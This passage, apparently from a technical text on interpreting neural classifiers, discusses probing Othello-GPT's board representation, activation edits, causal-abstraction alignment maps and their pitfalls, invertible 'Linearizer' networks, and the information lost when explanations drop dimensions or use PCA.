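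In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), on 20 million Othello games of legal but random moves. It receives only the list of squares played so far and predicts the next one. Nobody gave it the rules, the colours or the layout of the board. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy, trained without any games that open on the square C5, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

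After each move, each of the network's eight layers produces 512 activations. Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to determine from these activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes one weighted sum per state and picks the state with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe first passes the activations through a layer of ReLU units. The linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while the best nonlinear ones got 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

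### Why colour needs a product

Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Call a disc "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. Then

$$m = ct$$

is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since $t^2 = 1$, it follows that $c = mt$.

Suppose a linear probe can read $m$ and $t$ from the activations. To get the colour from them, it would have to compute some sum $am + bt + k$ that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

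| Owner | To move | Colour | Probe's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ($m = 1$) | Black ($t = 1$) | Black | $a + b + k$ |
| Yours ($m = -1$) | White ($t = -1$) | Black | $-a - b + k$ |
| Mine ($m = 1$) | White ($t = -1$) | White | $a - b + k$ |
| Yours ($m = -1$) | Black ($t = 1$) | White | $-a + b + k$ |

The sums for the two black discs add up to $2k$, and so do the sums for the two white discs. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights works. A disc is white when exactly one of the statements "this disc is mine" and "Black is to move" is true. This is the exclusive-or problem, the standard example of a rule that no linear boundary can express. The additive models failed on the tilted ellipse for the same reason, since its four test holes also differed only in the sign of a product.

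A nonlinear probe needs just two ReLU units to get around this, because

$$c = |m + t| - 1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - t) - 1.$$

The formula also works for empty squares if we set $m$ and $c$ to 0 for them. But the probe now extracts the owner and the turn from the activations and combines them to compute a colour that the activations themselves may not represent.

We can't tell from the algebra which description suits the network, so we have to find out by experiment. If the activations contained $c$ and $t$ instead, colour would be easy to read and we would have to multiply $c$ and $t$ to get ownership.

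### The same activations with new labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) did this experiment on the network that Li and colleagues had trained, and reported it in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The idea began as a side project of Neel Nanda's, which he describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The three researchers relabelled the discs as mine or yours and trained new linear probes. These are the results for the seventh of the eight layers they list.

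| Method | States | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |
| Linear probe on an untrained, random network | | 34.4% |
| Most likely colour for that square and move number | | 61.8% |

The linear probe's accuracy overstates how well it identifies colours, because about 47% of squares are empty, averaged over a game. Someone who knew which squares were empty and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 73% of the time, so the probe recovers hardly any information about colour.

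However, the random-network baseline seems too low. A probe that labelled every square empty would already get about 47%. In Li and colleagues' original experiments, linear probes for colour reached about 71% on a random network at the same layer. This higher baseline strengthens the case against the linear colour probe, because it means that training the network improved the probe's accuracy by only a few points.

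Relabelling loses no information as long as we know whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues infer this from the move number, since the players normally alternate. But a player with no legal move has to pass, and the network's input doesn't mark passes, so the move number can give the wrong player.

It makes sense for the network to use ownership because, as Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. With colours, the network would need one rule for Black and a mirror image of it for White, whereas with "mine" and "yours" it needs only the rule that a line of yours has to end in one of mine. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found the same contrast in a network they had trained themselves. Both groups also found attention heads, the parts of a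 transformer that bring in information from earlier moves, that respond only to one player's moves.

Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Since the force depends on the squared distance, the second description may be the natural one. Similarly, the drilling classifier's score is linear in the squared errors, whether or not an engineer prefers to think in terms of squares.

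### What the list of moves already gives away

A high accuracy is less impressive if a simple method can achieve it too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore trained classifiers on a summary of the moves: whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how long ago. The summary ignores flips, so it describes the board as it would be if discs never changed colour. The best of these classifiers gives a baseline, and the probe's score is the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

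$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

| Probe | Accuracy | Baseline without flips | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, colours | 0.74 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, colours | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe for colours does worse than the baseline, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The baseline's more flexible classifier doesn't fully explain the gap, since a linear classifier on the same summary also did slightly better than the probe (0.76). The linear probe for ownership, by contrast, must be picking up the effect of flips.

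Garg gave each probe only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier studies, which probably explains why the nonlinear probe reached 0.89 here and 98.7% in the earlier table. If so, describing squares as "mine or yours" also reduces the data a probe needs. The linear probe for ownership reached almost its full accuracy from the same few positions because it didn't have to learn a product.

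### Changing the board inside the network

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the network uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the related worry that the original nonlinear probes, rather than the network, may have computed the board state.

To test whether the network uses the information, Nanda and colleagues edited the activations. A linear probe for one square has a direction in activation space for each state. To change a disc from yours to mine, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction $v$ to the activations,

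$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

at each layer, and let the network finish its calculation. If it works out legal moves from this representation, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The list of moves it received hasn't changed.

They did this for 1,000 positions. If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong prediction counted twice.

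| Edit | No intervention | Gradient steps through the nonlinear probe | Adding the linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.10 errors means the network makes about one wrong prediction in twenty positions. Adding the linear direction works about as well as the original method of Li and colleagues, which adjusts the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matches the new board. Their method also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, for which the network can't have memorised the right moves. Errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

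This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy because it tests a prediction about the network's output. The probe was trained only to classify squares, not to find a direction that would change moves. If the network did not use that direction, the edit would not have affected its moves.

Li and colleagues also used their edits to explain single predictions. They changed the state of one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of a chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effects were the ones that made the move legal. This attributes the prediction to features that the network never received, since its input is a list of moves, not a board. The method can miss important squares when a move is legal along two lines. Changing a disc in one line leaves the move legal, so both lines could seem unimportant, as both sides of the 70 by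 70 parcel did.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the neurons that compute legal moves from the board. They tried to predict each neuron's activation using a small decision tree with conditions such as "this square is mine", "yours" or "empty". The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. A typical condition is that one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is yours and the one after that is mine, which makes the empty square a legal move. They didn't include black and white as alternative conditions, so the study doesn't compare the two descriptions.

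### Accurate probes and failed edits

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) show that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether edits made through it succeed. They trained networks of the same design on Othello and on three simpler games. Some of the simpler games let a player place a disc next to any of their own discs, and in some, discs never flip. The table shows the fraction of a trivial guess's error that a linear probe eliminates, where 1 is perfect. It also shows the effect of editing the activations through that probe, from −1 if the predictions still match the old board to +1 if they match the new one.

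| Game | Linear probe | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Simpler placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Simpler placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 |

The probe is perfect in the game where the edit fails most completely. In that game, each square can only ever hold one colour, so the network never has to represent colour separately from occupancy. A probe can still compute the owner from the square and whose turn it is, but there is no separate quantity to edit.

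The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues found that edits worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards. Hazineh and colleagues similarly found no effect in the last two layers, although their probes were most accurate there. The network has apparently already used the board by that stage. The 99.6% in the earlier table therefore comes from a layer where the board is easy to read but may no longer affect the moves. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by editing many layers.

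Small networks can also represent the board without using that representation to choose moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer network that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read most of the board from it, but editing its board representation didn't have the expected effect on its moves. Editing did have the expected effect in a network with four layers.

### The endgame

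If the network always computed legal moves from its representation of the board, that representation should be complete before the moves are. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer at which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly, and the first layer at which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the board was fully correct, and this became more common towards the end. The result was similar when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal.

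They suggest that the network has simpler methods for the endgame. Few squares are empty by then, and each of them is more likely to be a legal move, so a rough check of its neighbours may be enough. But the board still matters, since editing it after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may start with a rough method, then use the board to refine the result in later layers.

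Its predictions also get worse late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. They also found that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones, including illegal moves that would be legal if it were the other player's turn. To tell from the board that such a move is illegal, a network has to distinguish mine from yours, because swapping the two would make the move legal.

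All these results are for networks trained on random games. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. That network's predictions depend on more than the board, so an explanation in terms of the board alone would be incomplete.

### A second copy of the board?

Even if a direction affects the network's moves, the network may also represent a disc's owner elsewhere. Singh, Wen and colleagues tested for this at layer 5, where linear probes classified squares with 99.4% accuracy. For each square, they removed the two directions that the probe uses to separate the three states, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which they describe as random, and they concluded that the representation is unique.

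This is good evidence against a second linear copy in that layer, but the 33% accuracy is odd. Labelling every square empty would be right about 47% of the time over a whole game, so probably either the three states were equally common in the test or the new probe didn't train properly. The test also couldn't detect a copy that only a nonlinear probe can read.

### What 192 directions have in common

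With 64 squares and three states each, the linear probes have 192 directions, and nothing in their design relates one square to another. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe whose directions share parts. Each square $s$ has a vector $r_s$ of 52 numbers, each state $c$ has a vector $f_c$ of two numbers, and a linear map turns the activations into a 52 by 2 matrix $B$. The score for a square and a state is

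$$r_s^\top B f_c.$$

For any one square and state, this is still a weighted sum of the activations, but the vector for "mine" is now the same on every square. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate probes. When Lee and colleagues compressed the separate probes to the same size with a standard method, accuracy fell to 85%. Edits based on the new probe also changed the network's moves as expected.

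The square vectors reflect the layout of the board, which nobody had given to the network or the probe. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board. Part of this pattern comes from the game, because nearby squares often have related states. To measure this part, Lee and colleagues replaced the activations with random codes for the same boards. Row and column distances between squares then explained 24% of the variation in similarity between the vectors, compared with 54% for the real activations.

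Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network stores squares and owners as separate parts. The size of the vectors also matters for their argument, because with 64 numbers per square instead of 52, the probe could reproduce any set of separate linear probes, and high accuracy wouldn't be evidence of shared structure. The problem is worse for powerful nonlinear maps, which can fit almost any hypothesis about what a network computes.

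## Learned coordinate changes and how much freedom they should have

A powerful enough map can make almost any description of a network fit. Making the boundary linear doesn't even require a powerful map. Every classifier has a linear boundary when its own score, $z = f(x)$, is the feature, because the boundary is the point where $z$ equals the threshold.

### The score as a feature

Suppose a network looks for tumours in scans, and we explain its decision using its own output as the only feature. The explanation is that the scan's tumour score is 0.83, which is above the threshold of 0.5. This explanation has one feature with a weight of 1 and is exactly faithful, but it tells a doctor only what the network answered. The feature map is now the entire network, so the feature is as hard to understand as the network was.

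The courier's area is also the classifier's score, but it makes a better explanation because a customer can calculate it without running the classifier.

Ordinary neural networks already have this form. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of learned features $t$, and the last layer computes a weighted sum for each class $k$, $y_k = w_k \cdot t + b_k$. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is therefore

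$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot t + b_i - b_j = 0,$$

which is linear in $t$ however complicated the earlier layers are. In a small network, the features may even be readable. Four ReLU units can measure how far a drilled hole lies to the right, left, top and bottom of the mark. With weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2 and a threshold of 1, the boundary is a diamond in the plane and a flat surface in the four features. A network for photographs may have hundreds of learned features, and nobody has named them.

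Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, prove that most common networks can be rewritten exactly as a map $v$ followed by a linear step, provided the inputs are limited in size and outputs are measured relative to the output at a reference input. The map never sends two different inputs to the same point, and it preserves each input's distance from the reference, but not, in general, the distances between inputs. If the network takes $n$ numbers and returns $m$, $v$ produces $m + n$ numbers.

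With a single score, however, the formula reduces to $f(x) = \sigma v_1(x)$, up to a sign. The first new feature must be the score divided by a constant, and the other $n$ features keep the inputs distinct. For the centred ellipse and holes within 4 mm of the mark, one such map sends the hole at (2, 1) to (0.35, 1.98, 0.99). The linear step doubles the first number to get the score, 0.69, and ignores the other two. The linear step by itself therefore can't explain a decision, though Brown and colleagues use the decomposition for other purposes, such as detecting bias.

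### Running a network backwards

If the feature map is invertible, we can at least turn any point in feature space back into an input and look at it. Invertible networks make this possible by splitting the input into two parts and computing

$$y_1 = x_2 + F(x_1), \qquad y_2 = x_1.$$

To undo this, we read off $x_1 = y_2$ and then compute $x_2 = y_1 - F(y_2)$. The function $F$ can be any continuous function, even one that maps different inputs to the same output, because the block also passes on $x_1$ unchanged.

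Suppose the metal plate has a curved lower edge, $x_2 = x_1^2$ in centimetres, and a classifier accepts any hole above it. One block with $F(x_1) = -x_1^2$ gives $y_1 = x_2 - x_1^2$, and the boundary becomes the straight line $y_1 = 0$.

In *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019) stack many such blocks and finish with a linear layer. To explain a decision, they compute the input's features, move them straight to the boundary between the two most likely classes, and run the network backwards from there. The explanation is the difference between the original input and the resulting one.

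For a hole at (2, 5), the features are (1, 2). The nearest boundary point in feature space is (0, 2), which corresponds to a hole at (2, 4). So the explanation is that the hole would be on the edge if it were 1 cm lower. This is true, but the nearest point of the edge is at (2.22, 4.95), only 0.23 cm from the hole. An engineer who took 1 cm as the safety margin would overestimate the margin by a factor of about four.

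The features aren't unique either. If we replace the second feature with $y_1 + y_2$, the map is still invertible and the boundary is still $y_1 = 0$. The hole's features are now (1, 3), and the nearest boundary point is (0, 3), which corresponds to a hole at (3, 9), more than 4 cm away. The classifier gives the same answers with either set of features, so we can't use its answers to choose between them.

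The same ambiguity arises in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026), which studies networks that can discard dimensions. The paper argues that strictly invertible networks are poorly suited to classification because they must keep as many numbers as they receive. To run a network that discards dimensions backwards, the method adds extra coordinates to the output and chooses the closest input, measuring distance in the completed set of coordinates. Many choices of extra coordinates are valid, and each can give a different closest input.

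Zhuang and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on small photographs and reconstructed the inputs from its features with an error of around $10^{-6}$. They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy and showed its explanations for four images. The left half of an 8 fades as it moves towards the boundary with 3, and a line appears at the bottom of a 7 as it moves towards the boundary with 2. The classifier gives the two classes equal scores at the end of each path, so the pictures describe its behaviour correctly. They don't show whether a much smaller change to the pixels would also have reached the boundary, as a much smaller movement of the hole did.

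### A class that no such network can enclose

Invertible networks also have a limit that affects the drilling classifier. Suppose a continuous map $\varphi$ is onto, meaning that every point of the feature space is the image of some input, and the classifier accepts inputs with $w \cdot \varphi(x) \ge c$. Then the accepted inputs cannot all lie within a fixed distance of the mark. If they did, their features would be bounded, because a continuous map sends a closed, bounded region to a bounded one. But their features fill half of the feature space, which is unbounded.

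This argument works for any number of features, whereas the proof about closed curves covered only the plane. It doesn't need the map to be invertible, so it also applies to the networks of Ehrlich and colleagues. It doesn't apply to squaring or adding a dimension, because the mapped inputs then fill only part of the feature space.

An invertible network trained on the drilling data would therefore have to accept holes arbitrarily far from the mark. Its accepted region is also in one piece, so if that region includes the centre, it must also contain a path from the centre to the edge of the plate.

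This may never show up in a data set. Berman, Hallak and Shocher prove in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (2025) that a linear step between two invertible networks can fit any finite data set as closely as we like. They explain that the infinite region can lie where there are no data. The path of wrongly accepted holes could be so thin that no test hole falls on it.

### Redefining addition

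Berman and colleagues call this architecture a Linearizer. It has the form

$$f(x) = g_y^{-1}\bigl(A\,g_x(x)\bigr),$$

where $g_x$ and $g_y$ are invertible networks and $A$ is a matrix. The function $f$ is generally not linear in the ordinary sense, but it becomes exactly linear if we redefine addition and scaling as

$$u \oplus v = g^{-1}\bigl(g(u) + g(v)\bigr), \qquad a \odot u = g^{-1}\bigl(a\,g(u)\bigr),$$

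using $g_x$ for inputs and $g_y$ for outputs.

The courier's area rule is a simple example. Let both maps take logarithms and let $A$ add the two results, so that $f(x) = \exp(\log x_1 + \log x_2) = x_1x_2$. "Adding" now means multiplying, so the parcels (50, 30) and (2, 2) "add" to (100, 60). Their areas, 1,500 and 4, "add" to 6,000, the area of the combined parcel. We can follow this because we know what logarithms do. When $g_x$ is a trained network, the "sum" of two photographs depends on what the network has learned, which we may not understand.

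The matrix may also contain very little information. Berman and colleagues note that when $g_x$ and $g_y$ are separate, they can absorb everything in $A$ except its rank, which reduces $A$ to a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. For a classifier with one score, the linear step would then keep the first learned feature and drop the rest. That feature determines the score completely, so we are nearly back at $z = f(x)$.

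The matrix matters more when several functions share the same coordinates. In one demonstration, Berman and colleagues redraw photographs in the styles of different paintings, using the same $g_x$ and $g_y$ for every style and one matrix per style. The styles then differ only in their matrices, and mixing two matrices gives a mix of the two styles.

Another demonstration uses image generators that turn noise into a picture in many small steps. In a Linearizer, each step multiplies the new coordinates by a matrix, so we can multiply the matrices beforehand and generate the picture in one step. On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real faces, where lower is better, 100 steps scored 127 and the single combined step scored 131. Combining 1,000 steps into one scored 123. Berman and colleagues say these scores don't yet compete with those of the best systems.

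A Linearizer trained to recognise attributes of faces, such as glasses or blond hair, reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for a standard network, ResNet-50. This shows that the architecture can classify, but the paper doesn't examine what its coordinates mean or whether people can use them. A Linearizer can also learn to imitate an existing network. It is exactly linear in its own coordinates, but that linear description applies to the original network only as accurately as the Linearizer imitates it.

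### Matching a network to an algorithm

The freedom of the map matters even more when an explanation is meant to describe how a network reaches its answer. Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two results. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network works this way.

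The test runs the algorithm on one input, but with "left" set to its value for a second input. Then we make the same swap in the network. An invertible alignment map turns the network's activations for the first input into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent "left". We replace those with their values for the second input, apply the inverse map, and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

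In Othello-GPT, the probes learned only to classify squares, so the edits were an independent test. But researchers usually train the alignment map on the swaps themselves, while keeping the network frozen. A good result on new swaps is therefore weaker evidence about the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example of what can go wrong. A circuit computes $d_1$, which records whether the left pair is the same, and $d_2$, the final answer. It outputs $d_2$ and never uses $d_1$. The new coordinates are "left", which equals $d_1$, and "right", which is 1 if $d_1 = d_2$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the left pair is the same and the right pair is different, and we copy "left" from an input whose left pair is different.

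| | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Left | Right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No match |
| After the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Match |

The output is what the algorithm requires, since both pairs now count as different. The circuit passes every such test without ever comparing "left" with "right". The inverse map makes that comparison, because it has to compute $d_2$ from them.

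### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly if the alignment map can be any invertible function. We must be able to number the possible inputs one by one, as we can with texts. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activations that lead to it. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

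Roughly, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so the map can treat every swap separately and send it to activations that produce the required answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

The experiments go further than the theorem because some of the networks couldn't do the task. For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues used a small three-layer network, and a nonlinear map reached over 80% accuracy on swaps even when the network's weights were random. They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then picks the name. With random weights, models of every size matched it with 100% accuracy.

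Models of two sizes never learned the task in training. Their accuracy on swaps was higher before training, when they had learned nothing, than after it, possibly because their activations had become harder for the map to use.

The choice of map also changed conclusions about where a trained network stores information. With linear maps, accuracy for "left" and "right" fell sharply in the third layer of the small network, suggesting that the network stored the two comparisons in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in a network each variable is.

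However, a match was hard to find for one algorithm, which copies the first object before doing anything else. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the nonlinear map was too small to use it.

Linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. But once we allow nonlinear maps, we have no principled limit on how complicated they may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

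### Charging for complexity and testing on new names

One response is to penalise a map for its complexity. Researchers who work with probes have measured complexity in several ways, including how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and how long a description it needs. According to Sutter and colleagues, these researchers never agreed on how much complexity a given level of accuracy should justify.

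Comparing a network with its untrained version avoids some of this problem. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model started to learn the task with names after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, so its success is not evidence of what the model learned. One- and two-layer maps succeeded only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

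Another response is to test the map on unseen data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. The maps passed the ordinary tests, which used new sentences with the same names. But when Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy on swaps was low. A map that captured how the model tracks the order of names should also work for new names, so this is a much better test than changing only the sentences.

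### Are linear maps safe?

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. One reason, according to Geiger and colleagues, is that the next part of a system can easily read information that is linearly available. They also report that no one has yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a nonlinear representation of a variable. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have learned a nonlinear representation, storing each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude.

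*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. Its example is a rule that no competent language model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

In a version with two activations, the first, $a$, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the rest of the network doesn't use it. The network outputs "is" if the second, $b$, is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both have singular subjects, so $b = -1$ for both.

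The invertible linear map $z_1 = a$, $z_2 = b - a$ sends the man's sentence to (−1, 0) and the woman's to (1, −2). If we copy $z_1$ from the woman's sentence to the man's, we get (1, 0), and the inverse map gives $a = 1$ and $b = z_1 + z_2 = 1$. The network now writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but only the map connects $a$ and $b$.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another changes the output, even if the network doesn't connect the two directions.

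*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses only linear maps that never lengthen a vector in either direction. This restriction would exclude the map above, whose inverse turns (1, 0) into the longer vector (1, 1). But it would still allow rotations, which preserve all lengths, and *Parasite Features* contains a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

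The more worrying case involves the carry in addition, which a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed as a plausible variable for a model to use. We carry a one when adding 27 and 64, because 7 and 4 make 11, but nothing when adding 18 and 11. If a model has a variable for the carry, swapping in its value from the second sum should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of such sums right. Sutter and colleagues allowed slightly more freedom, a rotation followed by any invertible linear map of two coordinates, and the swaps then worked.

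They give three reasons to think that this, too, is a parasite. First, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the direction that changed the answer by 10 was at right angles to it. Second, removing both directions hardly affected ordinary addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when random pairs of directions were removed. This isn't proof, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Third, they could use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no normal method of addition would need.

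For comparison, they examined real subject-verb agreement, such as "the keys are". There, the unedited sentences already lay in the regions that produce the correct verbs, and the direction that separated them could line up with the direction that changed the verb.

### Explanations that predict something new

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and don't try to rule out complicated maps by definition. They compare it with older philosophical arguments that almost any object carries out any computation if we may freely match physical states to computational ones. In their view, even a contrived map provides real control over a network, so the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they don't think every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

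A good explanation, they argue, should also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes matches a pair of faces. If the child does this by comparing "same" with "same", the child should also manage with arrows pointing up or down. If not, the explanation was wrong or too broad. The same is true of the map that failed on new names.

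Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used linear maps to locate variables that helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. This supports linear maps in that setting, but Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and task.

If the model followed the rule about gender and verbs, it would write "the woman are" without any editing, and it doesn't. The carry is harder to dismiss, because the proposed algorithm gives the same sums as the model, and the map also worked on sums that it hadn't seen in training. But if the model relied on those two directions to carry, removing them should have ruined its addition. Removing them did not ruin it, and the map had not learned to produce that effect.

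## Explaining with fewer dimensions than the classifier uses

An invertible map preserves all the information in the input, but it usually needs at least as many numbers as the input has. People can only take in a few numbers or a flat picture, so explanations often drop features or combine them into fewer new ones. Inputs that the classifier treats differently can then look identical in the explanation. For simple classifiers, we can calculate how often such an explanation gets the decision wrong.

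### Dropping a feature

The centred ellipse accepts a hole if $x_1^2/9 + x_2^2/4 \le 1$. The ellipse has an area of $6\pi$, about 18.8, and the square from −4 to 4 mm in both directions has an area of 64. If the holes land evenly over that square, the classifier accepts 29.5% of them.

Now try to explain its decisions using only the horizontal error. Among holes with the same $x_1$, the vertical error ranges over 8 mm, and the classifier accepts a band of height $4\sqrt{1 - x_1^2/9}$. The share it accepts is therefore

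$$P(\text{accept} \mid x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 - \frac{x_1^2}{9}}$$

for $x_1$ between −3 and 3, and zero elsewhere. This is one half at $x_1 = 0$ and less everywhere else. No value of $x_1$ makes acceptance likelier than rejection, so the best rule is to reject every hole. That rule is wrong for 29.5% of holes and makes no use of $x_1$.

The vertical error $x_2$ does better alone. The share of holes accepted at a given $x_2$ is $\tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{1 - x_2^2/4}$, which is above one half when $x_2$ is between −1.49 and 1.49. A rule that accepts exactly the holes in that range is wrong for 16.5% of all holes.

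The loss also depends on where the holes land. If a more precise drill keeps them within 3 mm in both directions, the best rule based on $x_1$ accepts holes with $x_1$ between −1.98 and 1.98 and misclassifies 37.2% of them all.

A single feature explains some decisions perfectly, which these averages don't show. In the larger square, a quarter of the holes are more than 3 mm to the left or right, and the classifier rejects all of them whatever their vertical error. Being that far off to the side is therefore a sufficient reason for rejection. All the errors are among the other three quarters, where rejecting every hole is wrong 39% of the time.

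Sometimes the dropped feature hardly matters. Suppose a classifier accepts a hole if $x_1 + 0.1x_2 \le 0$, and we explain it with the rule $x_1 \le 0$. The two disagree only in a pair of thin triangles that make up 2.5% of the larger square. Nõmm illustrates this with two partly overlapping classes in three dimensions, where the third feature adds little. He points out that automatic feature selection may keep such a feature in the classifier, even though an explanation could leave it out. He doesn't calculate an error rate, so a reader can't tell whether the explanation would disagree with the classifier in 2.5% of cases or 29.5%.

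### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the features with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation among those at right angles to all the earlier components. People often keep two components and draw a scatter plot.

Such a plot can be easy to read because similar inputs tend to lie close together, but its axes are usually hard to interpret. For an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each axis is a weighted sum of all 784, so there may be no short way to describe what "further right" means. Two popular non-linear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbouring inputs together. The axes of a t-SNE plot have no formula, because the method only positions a given set of points and can position them differently on another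 run.

PCA also doesn't take the classifier into account, so it can discard the information the classifier uses. Suppose each jam jar is weighed full and then empty, and the weight of the glass typically varies by 10 grams and the weight of the jam by 1 gram, independently of each other. The first component is almost exactly the sum of the two measurements and captures 99.75% of the variation, but its correlation with the weight of the jam is only 0.05. If the weights of the glass and the jam are normally distributed and a classifier checks whether a jar contains more jam than average, the best rule based on this component is right 51.6% of the time. The second component captures 0.25% of the variation and is almost exactly the difference between the measurements, which is the weight of the jam.

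Projection can also fold the data, as squaring does. Wang and Telea give the example of points on a sphere in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. PCA flattens the sphere into a disc, so a point on the front lands on top of one on the back. If a classifier separates the front from the back, the plot mixes the two classes everywhere.

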